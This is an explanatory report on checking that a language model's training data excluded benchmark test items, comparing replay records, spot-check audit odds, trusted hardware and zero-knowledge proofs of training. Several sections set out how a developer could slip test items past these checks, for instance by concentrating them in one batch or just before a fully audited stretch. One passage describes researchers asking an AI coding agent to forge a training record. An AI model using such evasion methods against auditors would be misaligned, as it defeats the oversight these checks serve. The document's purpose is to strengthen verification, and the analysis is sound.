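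The vectors are public, so a trainer can work out which changes to the weights would leave the fingerprint the same. With one vector, such a change has to alter at least two weights in the row, and with l vectors it almost always has to alter at least l + 1.

A replay therefore also compares the full optimizer state and one randomly chosen weight. If the trainer found a change to 100 of 2 billion weights that affected neither the fingerprint nor the optimizer state, checking one random weight would reveal it only once in 20 million replays on average. Liu and Sharma's proven bound has to cover such cases, so it guarantees a much lower detection rate than they measured.

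Training on undeclared data is usually easier to catch, because it changes most of the weights and the optimizer state. In the tests, the fingerprint needed a tolerance of about one part in 100,000. Replacing one question in a batch of 80,000 items might change the weights by less than that, but it would probably still change the optimizer's running averages, which the recorder compares exactly.

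### Overheads and detection

Liu and Sharma tested the system on language models with between 100 million and 2.02 billion weights, checking 1% of steps. For the largest model, split across two NVIDIA H100 chips, training with the recorder on took at most 1.19 times as long as ordinary training and used at most 1.11 times as much memory. For the smallest model, copying the optimizer state out of the chip's memory and writing the record took most of the extra time. A short run of that model gave exactly the same training losses with the recorder on and off.

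The overhead measurements come from sharded training over 100 million tokens, 1/150,000 of the corpus in the running example. The record grows as the run continues, but the trainer can stream it to the verifier, who can check it on a single processor core without storing all of it.

The detection tests involved adding, removing or replacing training sequences. Checking 1% of steps caught all three changes almost every time once the amount of data changed reached levels that earlier research had found sufficient to plant harmful behaviour in a model. The changes caught included the kind of additions that Choi and colleagues' memorization test could not reliably detect.

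The changes in these tests were spread evenly over the run, so many steps were false and the recorder had to detect only one. If all of B is in one batch, the chance of a replay is again only 1%.

A trainer could also repeat the whole run until no false step is checked. To prevent this, Liu and Sharma allow one attempt per identifying number and treat an abandoned run as a failure. They add that at a 1% checking rate, a cheating trainer would need about 100 full runs to get a valid record. That estimate is wrong for a trainer who alters a single step, because that step has a 99% chance of going unchecked on the first run. The rule against abandoned runs could also be hard to apply to long training runs, which sometimes crash.

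In another experiment, Liu and Sharma looked for changes to a model that the fingerprint would miss. They started with an honestly trained model with 100 million weights and tried to change its predictions on one set of short texts while preserving its fingerprint and its predictions on another set. In one version, they allowed only changes that should, in exact arithmetic, leave the fingerprint untouched. The check still detected every altered model they reported. Trying to preserve the fingerprint also made it harder to change the chosen predictions without damaging the others. However, a determined trainer might find a better method, and larger models have more weights to adjust.

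### Claims about a model with public weights

When the trainer saves a checkpoint for release, the recorder adds a hash of all its weights. If the trainer then runs a few more steps on B before release, the released weights won't match the hash.

B's author can use the record's rolling hashes to search the declared data for the questions. The record covers every declared batch, so if the search finds no match, none of B's exact 32-token passages was in that data. The search can't find text that the trainer used but didn't declare.

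What outsiders can check depends on how much the developer releases. If the data, training program and weights are public, outsiders can check what the model trained on and whether the test questions were left out. If the developer publishes the weights, architecture and evaluation data but keeps the training data secret, they can still check whether the test questions were left out. They can check neither if the model is available only through an online service, because they have no weights to compare with the record.

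The verifier also needs the starting weights and optimizer state. If training starts from an existing model, that model needs its own record, as in proof-of-learning. Otherwise, a developer could take a model already trained on B, fine-tune it on other data, and produce a valid record that doesn't include B.

### Trusting the recorder

Liu and Sharma describe two ways to protect the recorder. The slower one runs it in a system that produces a cryptographic proof that a program ran correctly. The one they tested hides the recorder's keys inside an obfuscated program on the trainer's machine and looks for signs that someone has altered the Python functions it relies on. They describe this check as best-effort.

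If the trainer extracted the keys, it could sign a complete record of a run that never took place. Liu and Sharma consider the protection reasonable but don't claim it is exhaustive, and they didn't do a full professional security audit. They gave the software to an AI coding agent running the model Kimi K3 and asked it to produce a valid record that left out some of the training data. The agent hadn't succeeded after eight hours. A company with a valuable model to launch could afford to hire a team of specialists, who would have more time.

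A developer can also have someone else run the training. *AIBoMGen* (2026) describes a platform where users upload data and settings but can't run their own code. The platform trains the model, hashes the inputs and outputs, and signs a list of them. The verifier has to trust the platform's operator instead of the developer. This could suit small models, but a developer with its own training software would have to give up control of it. *AIBoMGen* suggests that protected hardware could eventually let users run more of their own code.

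*Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) proposes signed claims about a training run's datasets, code, software versions, settings and hardware, each tied to a hash of the finished model. A user can confirm that the claims refer to the exact files they downloaded, but still has to trust the signer.

### Training inside protected hardware

A trusted execution environment is an area of a processor that isolates a program and its memory from the rest of the machine, so that even someone who controls the operating system can't read or change them. The processor can also sign an attestation, a statement about the software it started and the data that software reported. Recent server processors can protect an entire virtual machine this way, and some NVIDIA chips can extend the protection to the calculations they perform.

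Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026), in *PAL\*M*, use an Intel server processor and an NVIDIA H100 to attest training as follows:

1. Intel's protected firmware hashes the virtual machine's software as it starts.
2. The NVIDIA chip provides a signed report on its firmware and settings, and sets up an encrypted connection with the virtual machine.
3. The training program hashes the settings, the model's architecture, the tokenizer and the training data. It trains the model and hashes the finished weights.
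4. The processor combines these hashes with the hash of the software, and a protected Intel component signs the result.

The verifier checks the signature and compares the software's hash with that of a program it has inspected. It can then conclude that this program ran on data with a particular hash and produced weights with a particular hash. If the program trains only on the data it hashes, this establishes that the weights came from that data alone, without revealing the data or the weights. This covers every step, so catching B in a single batch doesn't depend on the verifier happening to replay that batch.

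### Hashing data in random order

A large corpus won't fit in protected memory, so the program has to read documents from an ordinary disk. It has to hash each document as it reads it for training, because the trainer could change documents on the disk after an initial hash of the corpus. But training software usually reads documents in random order, and an ordinary chain of hashes would give a different result for every order.

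Chantasantitam and colleagues multiply the hashes and keep the remainder after dividing the product by a large prime. As a small example, suppose three documents have hashes 3, 4 and 5 and the prime is 11. The product is 60 in any order, which leaves a remainder of 5. Reading the last document twice would make the product 300, which leaves a remainder of 3, so the result can also reveal repeated data. The program includes each document's position in its hash so that the trainer can't supply one document when the program requests another.

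This took about 2.4 milliseconds per record when training GPT-2 with 124 million weights, and added 24 minutes to a run that otherwise took 401 minutes. When the whole dataset fitted in protected memory, hashing and attestation added a few seconds. For fine-tuning models with up to 8 billion weights, the overhead was at most 2.3%.

At the same speed, hashing the 15 trillion tokens in the running example as sequences of 1,024 tokens would take about 10,000 core-hours, or about $1,000 at ten cents per core-hour.

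### What the hardware can sign about a dataset

The same method can attest to how data was processed before training. For example, the processor can sign a statement that a particular cleaning program turned one dataset into another. This would connect a commitment to the raw web pages with a commitment to the training text, without making either the pages or the text public. The processor can also sign statistics about a dataset, or confirm that two different kinds of hash came from the same data, which would let a trainer connect the order-independent hash from training to a hash it had published earlier.

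Cleaning uses little computation per document, so hashing accounts for a larger share of the total. In Chantasantitam and colleagues' test, preprocessing took 379 seconds with hashing and attestation and 236 seconds without. The trainer has to do this only once for each version of the dataset.

A trainer could combine statements about cleaning, training, fine-tuning and evaluation by checking that the output hash from each stage matches the input hash for the next. The evaluation statement covers the model, the test questions and the score, so a verifier could trace a benchmark result back to the training data. Balan and colleagues want to do this with zero-knowledge proofs, which wouldn't require trust in a chip maker.

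The trainer would still need separate evidence that B is absent from the corpus.

### The cost of confidential mode

Chantasantitam and colleagues compared their system with training that already used protected hardware, so their figures don't include the overhead of the protection itself. That overhead comes mainly from encrypting data as it moves between chips. *The Serialized Bridge* (2026) found that the basic matrix calculations on NVIDIA's B300 took almost exactly as long with protection as without it. But when software for answering users' requests ran with protection, it lost about 10% of its performance on a slower chip and about 26% on the B300. Faster chips spend less time calculating, so delays in moving data take up a larger share of the total time.

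Each chip training a large model usually works on part of the batch or part of the model, so it has to exchange results with the others frequently. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training*, found that using trusted execution environments (TEEs) made training steps on four NVIDIA chips 8.68 times as long on average, and 41.6 times as long for GPT-2-XL, the largest version of GPT-2. Sending fewer, larger messages reduced this to 3.03 times.

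Newer measurements found much lower overhead. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, trained models with about 41 billion and 43 billion weights on eight B200 chips. Protection added about 10% to 13% to the training time, all of it from encrypting traffic between the chips. Using 8-bit numbers for the 41-billion-weight model raised the overhead to 24%, because the calculations became faster but the communication didn't.

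Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, whose name suggests a commercial interest in the technology, so independent measurements would be useful. Their hardware, software and ways of dividing the work all differed from those of Lee and colleagues, so the improvement isn't due to the newer chips alone. They used a single machine and didn't measure how long attestation takes. Frontier training uses many machines, and Asad and Grunseid note that the protected mode blocks a fast method of sending data directly between chips in different machines.

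Chantasantitam and colleagues haven't solved attestation for such a run either. Each machine could sign a statement about its share of the data, and anyone could multiply the hashes of these shares to get a hash of the whole corpus. But the researchers leave open how to verify all the statements together and what happens if some machines are compromised.

*Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) proposes a way to use older chips that lack built-in protection. A protected processor keeps the model and optimizer state, sends most of the calculations to an unprotected chip, and repeats a random sample to check the answers. The paper applies this to training that adds noise to protect personal data. Using the method to check for contamination would bring back the problem of random checks.

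### Trust in the software and the chip maker

Intel's attestation mainly shows which software the protected machine started with. If the training program has a security flaw, a trainer could exploit it to change the weights during the run. The final attestation would contain a genuine hash of the altered weights and the hash of a program the verifier had approved.

A second paper from the group, Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues' *Enabling Verifiable Output Lineage for Virtualized ML Workload Execution* (2026), adds a monitor that checks where a program writes data and which functions it calls. If anything other than the requested operation changes the output, the monitor marks the result invalid. Answering a request took 1.07 times as long on average for a decision tree and 2.13 times as long for a small neural network. The tests covered only small models answering requests, so the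 overhead of monitoring a large training run is unknown.

The verifier also has to trust Intel and NVIDIA to design the chips correctly, protect the signing keys and provide the right reference values for their firmware. Chantasantitam and colleagues used an automated tool to verify their protocol, but they assume that the hardware works as intended. They leave out physical attacks, such as intercepting signals between the processor and its memory.

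Researchers have published physical attacks on this kind of hardware. These attacks matter more for claims about training than for ordinary cloud computing, where a customer mainly wants protection from the company that runs the data centre. A trainer that owns its machines can open them and has a reason to forge the result. A verifier could reduce this risk by requiring training to run in a data centre that the trainer doesn't control.

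## Whether spot checks catch a few inserted benchmark items

Protected hardware can attest to every step of a run, but a verifier who relies on replay usually checks only a sample. The share of steps that the verifier replays is the audit rate, q. Suppose the trainer altered k steps, and the verifier picks steps at random after the trainer has committed to the record. Each altered step escapes with probability 1 − q, so the chance that the verifier replays at least one of them is about

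1 − (1 − q)^k

With an audit rate of 1%, this gives:

| Altered steps | Chance of replaying at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 9.6% |
| 69 | 50% |
| 300 | 95% |
| 1,000 | 99.996% |

At a given audit rate, the length of the run doesn't affect the chance of catching a single altered step. In the running example, an audit rate of 1% means replaying 9,375 steps, and a single altered step still has a 99% chance of going undetected.

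Since all of B fits in one batch, the trainer can insert it by altering one step. If it put each item in a different batch, the verifier would almost certainly replay one of the altered steps. The trainer therefore controls its risk of being caught by choosing how widely to spread B. To have a 95% chance of replaying at least one altered step, the verifier would need an audit rate of 26% if ten steps were altered, and 95% if only one was.

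These odds also hold only if the verifier can replay single steps. Liu and Sharma's recorder can, but a verifier who works from checkpoints saved every 1,000 steps has to start at a checkpoint and repeat every step up to the chosen one. With about ten chosen steps in each 1,000-step segment, that would mean replaying roughly 91% of the run. Picking nine of the 937 segments and replaying those in full takes much less computation, but k is then the number of altered segments. A trainer who alters 300 steps within one segment then has about a 1% chance of being caught, instead of 95%.

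### When a replayed step looks wrong

Replaying an altered step is useful only if the result fails the check. If an altered step fails with probability r when the verifier replays it, and the steps are independent, the chance of catching the trainer is

1 − (1 − q × r)^k

With bit-exact replay, r is practically 1 unless the trainer produces an exact forgery. The odds in the table then apply unchanged, and the trainer does best by putting B into as few steps as possible.

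A verifier who must tolerate hardware noise may have a much lower r. Suppose the tolerance hides changes to up to 80 of the 80,000 items in a batch. The trainer can then divide B among 13 batches that all pass, so r is zero and even auditing every step finds nothing. If the noise varies and one altered step in ten fails, the chance of catching 300 altered steps drops from 95% to 26%. The trainer therefore does better against this verifier by spreading B out.

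Replaying whole segments makes a small insertion even harder to detect. Choi and colleagues divide the replay error by the distance the weights moved during the segment. One copy of B is one part in 80,000 of a 1,000-step segment, so a proportional error would be about 0.001% of that distance. That error could grow over the following steps, but the hardware noise would grow too.

### The guarantee for a single step

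Liu and Sharma claim near-certain detection at a 1% audit rate, but in their tests they spread the changes evenly over the training run. They also define a meaningful amount of data as enough to plant harmful behaviour, which may differ from the amount needed to raise a benchmark score.

Their theorem gives a much weaker guarantee for one altered step. It limits the chance that a run with at least k invalid steps passes to ε^k, where, leaving out the negligible chance of breaking the cryptography,

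ε = 1 − q × g/n

Here n is the number of weights in the model, and g is the smallest number of weights that a trainer must change to leave the fingerprint intact. With q = 1%, ε is at least 0.99. If g is 100 and the model has 2 billion weights, ε is 0.9999999995. The theorem then guarantees only a one-in-2-billion chance of catching a trainer who alters a single step, and about one in 2 million if the trainer alters a thousand steps.

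Those figures cover the worst case, in which the trainer changes a few weights by hand and leaves the optimizer state alone. Training on different data normally changes both. When both change, the proof limits the chance of escaping detection to 0.99 per altered step, which agrees with the simple formula.

### How much a few exposures raise a score

Whether the trainer would bother to insert benchmark questions depends on how much a few exposures help. Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) measured this in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* by training models with up to 1.6 billion weights on text to which they had deliberately added questions from seven benchmarks. They repeated some questions 4 times and others up to 144 times, and kept 10,000 questions out of the data for comparison.

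The table shows how many percentage points higher two of their models scored on the repeated questions. Both models trained on about 20 tokens per weight, a ratio called Chinchilla-optimal after the model that popularised it. The last column gives the chance that exactly replaying 1% of steps catches a trainer who adds all of B to one batch per exposure.

| Exposures | Gain, 124 million weights | Gain, 1.6 billion weights | Chance of being caught |
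|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5.9 | 15.6 | 3.9% |
| 12 | 14.7 | 30.3 | 11% |
| 144 | 54.2 | 43.3 | 76% |

In preliminary tests, a single exposure often made a difference of only one or two points, which was within the margin of error.

The gain grows with the size of the model and shrinks as the model trains on more clean text. When Bordt and colleagues trained both sizes on the same 7 billion tokens, four exposures raised the smaller model's score by 5 points and the larger model's by 20. Twelve exposures raised the smaller model's score by 18 points when it trained on twice the Chinchilla amount of text, but gave no measurable gain at 15 times the Chinchilla amount. *Train Once, Answer All* (Bordt and Pawelczyk, 2025) repeated the experiment on a model with 1.5 billion weights, trained on about seven times the Chinchilla amount. Four exposures raised the score by about one point, and 144 raised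 it by 19.

*Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) found the same dilution in models with 8 billion weights. It inserted texts into corpora of 100 billion and 500 billion tokens, and the models memorised a text better when it made up more of the corpus. For a model with 405 billion weights, 15 trillion training tokens is only about 1.9 times the Chinchilla amount, so such a model might retain more than the heavily trained small models did, but none of these experiments tested a model close to that size.

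Questions that require a long written answer seem to need more repetition in the training data before they raise a model's score. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) added between 1 and 3,162 copies of MATH, a set of 5,000 competition problems, to the training data of models with up to 344 million weights. With ten copies or fewer, the models scored about as badly as models trained without any. At around 100 copies, scores jumped to nearly the maximum. The gain disappeared when the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers, so the models had memorised the text instead of learning the mathematics.

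Even one copy of MATH made the models noticeably better at predicting the reference solutions, although it didn't help them produce correct answers. That copy was about one part in 4,900 of the largest model's training data, compared with one part in 75 million for B, so the experiment is weak evidence of what one copy of B would do in a frontier run.

### Early and late insertions

The effect of an insertion fades as training continues. Bordt and colleagues took a partly trained version of OLMo with 7 billion weights and inserted four benchmarks into its training data, four times each. Scores rose by 17 points on average. After another 25,000 steps on clean text, 87% of that gain had disappeared, and on two of the benchmarks the model no longer differed measurably from the clean version.

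Part of the reason is weight decay, a common setting that shrinks every weight slightly at each step. If the learning rate is γ and the decay setting is λ, each step multiplies the contribution of all earlier steps by 1 − γλ. With γ at 0.0001 and λ at 0.1, each step removes one part in 100,000, so 37% of a contribution remains after 100,000 steps and less than 1% after 500,000. In a small model, forgetting was even faster than this calculation predicts. Bordt and colleagues applied the calculation to Llama 3 405B, using an assumed decay setting, and concluded that the finished model has probably forgotten the first tenth of its data.

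Bigger models forget more slowly. The forgetting curves for the 1-billion-weight and 7-billion-weight versions of OLMo matched when the researchers trained the larger one on 5.9 times as many tokens, which is also the ratio of their sizes. If that pattern continued to 405 billion weights, a model of that size would need about 59 times as many tokens as the 7-billion-weight model to forget the same amount, but two models are weak evidence for such a long extrapolation.

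A score that has faded can also be misleading, because the model may still retain what it learned from the test items. *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination* (2026) describes an experiment in which models trained on five copies of a test set within the first 500 steps of continued training. Their scores spiked and then fell back to the level of clean models. Later fine-tuning on similar tasks widened the gap between the contaminated and clean models again, so the contaminated models hadn't lost the information. Schaeffer and colleagues found the opposite in small models that had trained on many copies of MATH. Fine-tuning on separate practice problems made those models worse at predicting the test solutions. It isn't clear which result would hold for a large model that saw the test items only a few times, so a verifier can't assume that early insertions are harmless.

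Benchmark items inserted during fine-tuning are not followed by such a long run of clean text. In *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025), researchers fine-tuned a 7-billion-weight model on 10,000 clean examples plus three copies of six benchmarks. The model averaged 53.3% on those benchmarks, compared with 42.5% for a model fine-tuned on 15,000 clean examples. On two of the six, it beat a model fine-tuned on 1.2 million clean examples.

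### Insertions that are useful and hard to catch

A trainer facing exact replay would probably put all of B in each of a few batches late in the main run. These batches would need to come late enough that little of the effect fades, but before the learning rate is too low for a step to change the weights much. At an audit rate of 1%, the chance of catching at least one of four such batches is 3.9%. Adding B during fine-tuning would work at least as well if the verifier audits that stage no more closely.

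The trainer might not gain as much as the experiments suggest. Bordt and Pawelczyk used batches of about 2.1 million tokens, so each question made up nearly eight times as much of a step as it would in a batch of 16 million. Bordt and colleagues found that repetitions spaced evenly through training raised scores more than repetitions clustered near the end. The trainer could compensate by filling a batch with 80 copies of B, which would still alter only one step. But the weights change only once per step, so 80 copies in one batch are unlikely to teach the model as much as 80 separate exposures, though none of these studies tested such a batch.

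An insertion large enough to raise a benchmark score might also leave a trace that a verifier could detect in the finished model. Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data*, applied several memorization tests to a Hubble model with 8 billion weights. They report the chance that each test ranks a contaminated question above a clean one, which would be 0.5 for guessing. For questions the model had seen once, this chance was between 0.52 and 0.56. It rose to between 0.66 and 0.79 for 16 exposures, and to at least 0.96 for 64 or more.

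Memorization tests are therefore weakest for the same insertions that spot checks tend to miss. Pooling the questions would help, since with 1,000 inserted questions and 1,000 comparable clean ones, a value of 0.55 would be about four standard errors above chance. But most benchmarks have no such clean set. The corpus in the running example is also 30 times larger than the one used to train the Hubble model, which would weaken the trace that inserted questions leave.

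### Auditing the end of training in full

If late insertions are the most useful, the verifier can concentrate on the later parts of training. Replaying the last tenth of the main run in full, and 1% of the rest, would take 10.9% of the original computation. If the run cost $60 million to $120 million, the replay would cost about $6.5 million to $13 million. Supervised fine-tuning is usually much shorter than the main run, so replaying all of it would add little to the total.

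The trainer could respond by inserting B just before the fully audited last tenth of training. Some of the gain would then fade, and adding exposures to offset this would raise the risk of detection. At an audit rate of 1%, 36 altered steps have a 30% chance of detection, and 144 have a 76% chance. Auditing the last tenth may not be enough if large models forget as slowly as the OLMo comparison suggests, or if fine-tuning restores the advantage. This defence also requires exact replay.

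### Making a small risk unattractive

A verifier who can't raise the odds can try to raise the penalty. Suppose a trainer gains G from an undetected insertion, loses L if caught, and has a probability p of being caught. Cheating has a negative expected value if

L > G × (1 − p)/p

If a better score is worth $10 million and 1% of steps are audited, the loss from being caught has to exceed $990 million to deter a developer from altering one step. It has to exceed about $240 million for four altered steps, but only about $3 million for 144. Exposure might cost a large developer that much in lost customers. A small company can't lose more than it has, so a penalty above that amount wouldn't deter it further.

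Repeated cheating is somewhat more likely to be caught. A developer who alters one step in each of ten models has a 9.6% chance of being caught at least once, and exposure could cast doubt on all ten. This risk deters only developers who care about their later releases.

Heavy penalties also require a very low rate of false alarms. If replay wrongly flagged one in 100,000 correctly reported steps, a verifier who replayed 9,375 steps would have a 9% chance of accusing an honest trainer. The verifier could repeat a failed check on other hardware before drawing a conclusion. Widening the tolerance would also reduce false alarms, but it would let more small insertions pass.

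### Committing to every step

When a trainer commits to every step, as in Liu and Sharma's system, a false entry is exposed only if somebody replays that step. But the trainer can't later change its account of the steps the first audit didn't check, so a verifier who becomes suspicious of a score can replay more of the run, provided the trainer has kept the data and checkpoints. Ten independent audits of 1% of the steps would raise the chance of finding a single altered step to 9.6%. Raising it close to 100% requires checking nearly every step, by full replay, protected hardware or a cryptographic proof that covers the entire run.

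## Zero-knowledge proofs of training

A zero-knowledge proof of training covers every step of a training run without revealing the dataset or the weights to the verifier. The trainer publishes a commitment to a dataset D and another to a model M, then proves that M = Train(D), where Train is a training program that both sides have agreed on. *ZKBoost* (Melissaris, Polychroniadou and colleagues, 2026) defines proof of training this way for XGBoost, a popular program that learns from tables of data.

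The equation rules out undeclared data because adding benchmark B to a single batch would almost certainly change the weights, and the trainer would then have to prove a false statement.

The proof shows that running the agreed program on D produces exactly these weights, but not what happened on the trainer's machines. If the trainer committed to D and its order before the run, that is enough for the second link, because the model is the one that D alone would have produced, whatever else the trainer ran.

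### Training in whole numbers

These proofs use arithmetic in a finite field, here the whole numbers from 0 to p − 1, where p is a prime. After each operation, only the remainder on division by p is kept. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) converts a model's numbers by multiplying them by a fixed scale, rounding down and taking the remainder. With a scale of 10 and p = 97, 0.3 becomes 3, and −0.5 becomes −5, whose remainder is 92. Real systems use a prime of about 2²⁵⁵.

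Whole-number arithmetic gives the same result on every machine, so the verifier doesn't need the tolerance that makes replay unreliable for detecting small insertions. But the trainer has to use this arithmetic during training, or the proof will be about a slightly different model. Melissaris and colleagues found that their whole-number version of XGBoost came within 1% of the usual version's accuracy. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, the 2025 preprint discussed earlier, reports a 2% to 3% rise in perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text.

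Taking remainders also lets a trainer cheat. With p = 97, 100 is the same as 3, so a trainer could choose intermediate values that wrap around and make a wrong calculation look right. Melissaris and colleagues require an extra proof that each value stays within a permitted range. They say the weakness affects proofs about machine learning in general.

### A sumcheck on two short lists

Most of the computation in a training step is matrix multiplication, and each entry in the result is a sum of products. The sumcheck protocol lets a verifier check such a sum without adding it up.

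Suppose the trainer has two secret lists, (1, 2, 2, 4) and (3, 1, 4, 5), and claims that multiplying them entry by entry and adding the products gives 33.

1. The trainer splits each list in half and draws a straight line from each number in the first half to its partner in the second. In the first list, 1 goes to 2 and 2 goes to 4, which gives the lines 1 + X and 2 + 2X. In the second, 3 goes to 4 and 1 goes to 5, which gives 3 + X and 1 + 4X.
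2. It multiplies the matching lines, adds the results and sends the verifier the sum: (1 + X)(3 + X) + (2 + 2X)(1 + 4X) = 5 + 14X + 9X².
3. The verifier checks that the values at X = 0 and X = 1 add up to the claim. They are 5 and 28, which make 33.
4. The verifier picks a random number, say 3. The formula gives 128 at X = 3. At that point on the lines, the lists have shrunk to (4, 8) and (6, 13), and the trainer now has to show that their products add up to 128.
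5. The trainer repeats the process. The new lines are 4 + 4Y and 6 + 7Y, and their product is 24 + 52Y + 28Y². The values at 0 and 1 are 24 and 104, which make 128.
6. The verifier picks another random number, say 2, and the formula gives 240. Each list has shrunk to one number, 12 and 20, and 12 × 20 = 240, so the verifier accepts.

The verifier needs the 12 and the 20 for the last check. The trainer committed to both lists at the start with a polynomial commitment, which lets it prove the value at any such random point without revealing the original entries. To make the protocol zero-knowledge, the trainer also masks the formulas and final values with random numbers.

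Now suppose the trainer claims 34. The true formula would fail step 3, so the trainer has to send a different one, perhaps 6 + 14X + 8X². This passes step 3 but gives 120 at X = 3, where the true formula gives 128. The trainer then has to prove another false claim, which won't match the committed lists when it is checked against them at the end.

Two different formulas of this kind agree at no more than two values of X, so a cheating trainer avoids detection only if the verifier picks one of them. If p were 1,009, the chance of this would be at most 2 in 1,009 per round. Liang and colleagues' longest sumcheck takes 23 rounds and, with the prime they use, has less than one chance in 2²⁴⁸ of accepting a false sum.

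Each round halves the lists, so lists of 4,096 numbers take 12 rounds. To check a matrix product, the verifier picks a random mixture of the rows and another of the columns, which reduces the problem to one pair of lists. Multiplying two 4,096-by-4,096 matrices the ordinary way takes about 69 billion multiplications. The trainer sends 36 numbers in the sumcheck for that product, not counting the proofs about the committed matrices.

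The trainer can also produce the proof without a live verifier by using the Fiat–Shamir method, which derives each "random" number by hashing everything the trainer has committed to and sent so far. Anyone can check the resulting file later.

### Lookups for non-linear functions

Some parts of a language model, such as its activation functions, don't reduce to a few additions and multiplications. For these, the trainer proves that each of its secret input-output pairs is a row in a public table of inputs and outputs.

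Suppose the table gives outputs 0, 0, 1 and 3 for inputs 0, 1, 2 and 3. The trainer used the function three times, with the pairs (2, 1), (1, 0) and (2, 1). The verifier picks a random number, say 10, and both sides turn each pair into input + 10 × output. The table rows become 0, 1, 12 and 33, and the trainer's pairs become 12, 1 and 12. The trainer commits to how often it used each row: once for 1 and twice for 12. The verifier then picks another random number, say 4, and the trainer proves that

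1/(4 + 12) + 1/(4 + 1) + 1/(4 + 12) = 1/(4 + 1) + 2/(4 + 12)

The left side comes from the trainer's pairs and the right side from the table. If the trainer had claimed that an input of 2 gives 3, the left side would contain 1/(4 + 32), which no row of the table could match. Both sides are sums, so the trainer can prove the equation with sumchecks.

Softmax, the function that turns a model's scores into probabilities, needs exponentials over a very wide range. *VeriLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) splits each input into five parts and looks up each part in its own table of 65,536 rows. It then multiplies the five results, which works because the exponential of a sum is the product of the exponentials. A single table for the whole range would need about 10²⁴ rows. Liang and colleagues' system uses a similar method, but softmax still takes 56% to 64% of its proving time, while the sumchecks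 for the model's main weight matrices take about a tenth.

*zkDL* (Sun, Bai and colleagues, 2023) handles ReLU, an activation function that keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero, without lookup tables. The trainer commits to the size and sign of every input to the function. The correct outputs then follow by multiplication, both when the model makes a prediction and when the trainer calculates how to adjust the weights.

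### Folding the steps into one proof

A proof for one training step covers the prediction, the calculation of the adjustments and the change to the weights. To join two steps, the trainer uses the same commitment for the weights at the end of the first step and the start of the second. But the running example would then need 937,500 proofs, and the verifier would have to check them all.

*Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) presents Kaizen, a system that uses recursion to combine the proofs for all the training steps into one. Checking a proof is a short calculation, so the trainer can prove that it did the check correctly. The proof for step 2 shows that step 2 is right and that the trainer checked a valid proof for step 1. The proof for step 3 covers step 3 and the proof for step 2 in the same way, and so on. The verifier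 checks only the last proof, which is 1.63 MB and takes 130 milliseconds to check, however long the run was. The trainer doesn't have to decide the number of steps in advance.

Sun and colleagues instead have the trainer commit to the intermediate values of every layer and step, so the proof doesn't have to follow the order of training. The trainer can stack the matrices from many steps and prove all the multiplications together. Stacking 1,024 matrices adds only ten rounds to the sumcheck, but the trainer has to keep the intermediate values from all the stacked steps until it makes the proof.

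Unlike spot checks, either method is as likely to catch a trainer who alters one step as one who alters them all. Liang and colleagues put the chance of accepting a false result at about one in 2¹²⁷ for a single pass through a model. If each of the 937,500 steps carried the same risk, the total risk would still be about one in 2¹⁰⁷.

### Systems that commit to the training data

*A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (Peng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes verifiable training from verifiable testing. Verifiable training shows that the weights came from running the declared procedure on committed data. Verifiable testing shows that a reported score came from a committed model and a declared test, but not how the trainer produced the model. For a claim about contamination, the first thing to check in any system is whether the statement it proves includes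 a commitment to the training data.

Garg, Goel and colleagues introduced the formal definition of such a proof in *Experimenting with Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training* (2023) and built one for logistic regression, a simple method for sorting records into two classes. Their model has about a thousand weights and was trained on 262,144 records, or 4 GB of data. The trainer spends almost an hour on calculations that depend only on the data, then less than ten minutes on those that also depend on the model. The proof is less than 350 MB.

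zkDL extended this to neural networks. For a network with eight layers and 10 million weights, trained on small photographs in batches of 64, it takes less than a second to prove each step on a graphics chip. Kaizen takes about 15 minutes per step for VGG-11, an image-recognition network of about the same size, with batches of 16. The two times aren't directly comparable because the networks differ and Kaizen's proofs also cover the checking of earlier proofs. For a run of 78,000 steps, the length of Jia and colleagues' image-recognition runs, proving would take less than 22 hours at zkDL's speed and more than two years at Kaizen's.

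### Proving the destination instead of the path

*Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity* (Tan, Gascón and colleagues, 2025) shows how to prove that the finished model is close to the best possible model for the committed data, without proving the training steps. The size of the statement to be proved therefore doesn't depend on how many steps the trainer took.

The method applies only to convex problems, in which the loss is shaped like a bowl with a single lowest level. For example, if a model has one weight w and a loss of (w − 3)², the loss is lowest at w = 3 and its slope is 2(w − 3). If the slope at the finished weight is 0.02, w must be 0.01 from the best value regardless of how it was trained, so the training history isn't needed.

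This would be a good defence against undeclared data if language models had a convex loss. The proof would fail if B had moved the weights further from the optimum than the permitted distance, though a smaller shift would pass, as it does in a replay with a tolerance. But a language model's loss has many low points, and different runs on the same data end in different ones, so the data doesn't determine a single best model to compare with.

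Tan and colleagues also identify a weakness in proofs of the whole path. A trainer who picks the random seed can bias the model while running every step correctly. The trainer could also make twenty honest runs with different seeds and release the model that scores best on B, and all twenty proofs would be valid. As with Choi and colleagues' protocol, the remedy is a seed that the trainer can't choose.

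### Fine-tuning models with billions of weights

The largest models for which researchers have proved training steps are language models, but only with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that takes less compute. The trainer freezes the original weights and learns a small correction to some of them. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, the correction is the product of two smaller matrices, for example 4,096 × 8 and 8 × 4,096. The trainer then adjusts 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

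Liao and colleagues proved one LoRA step on a single text for models with 3 to 13 billion weights. Proving took 122 to 249 seconds on one NVIDIA A100 chip, and making the commitments took another 156 to 554 seconds. The verifier needed less than four seconds. LoRA freezes most of the weights, so the trainer should be able to reuse much of the commitment in later steps.

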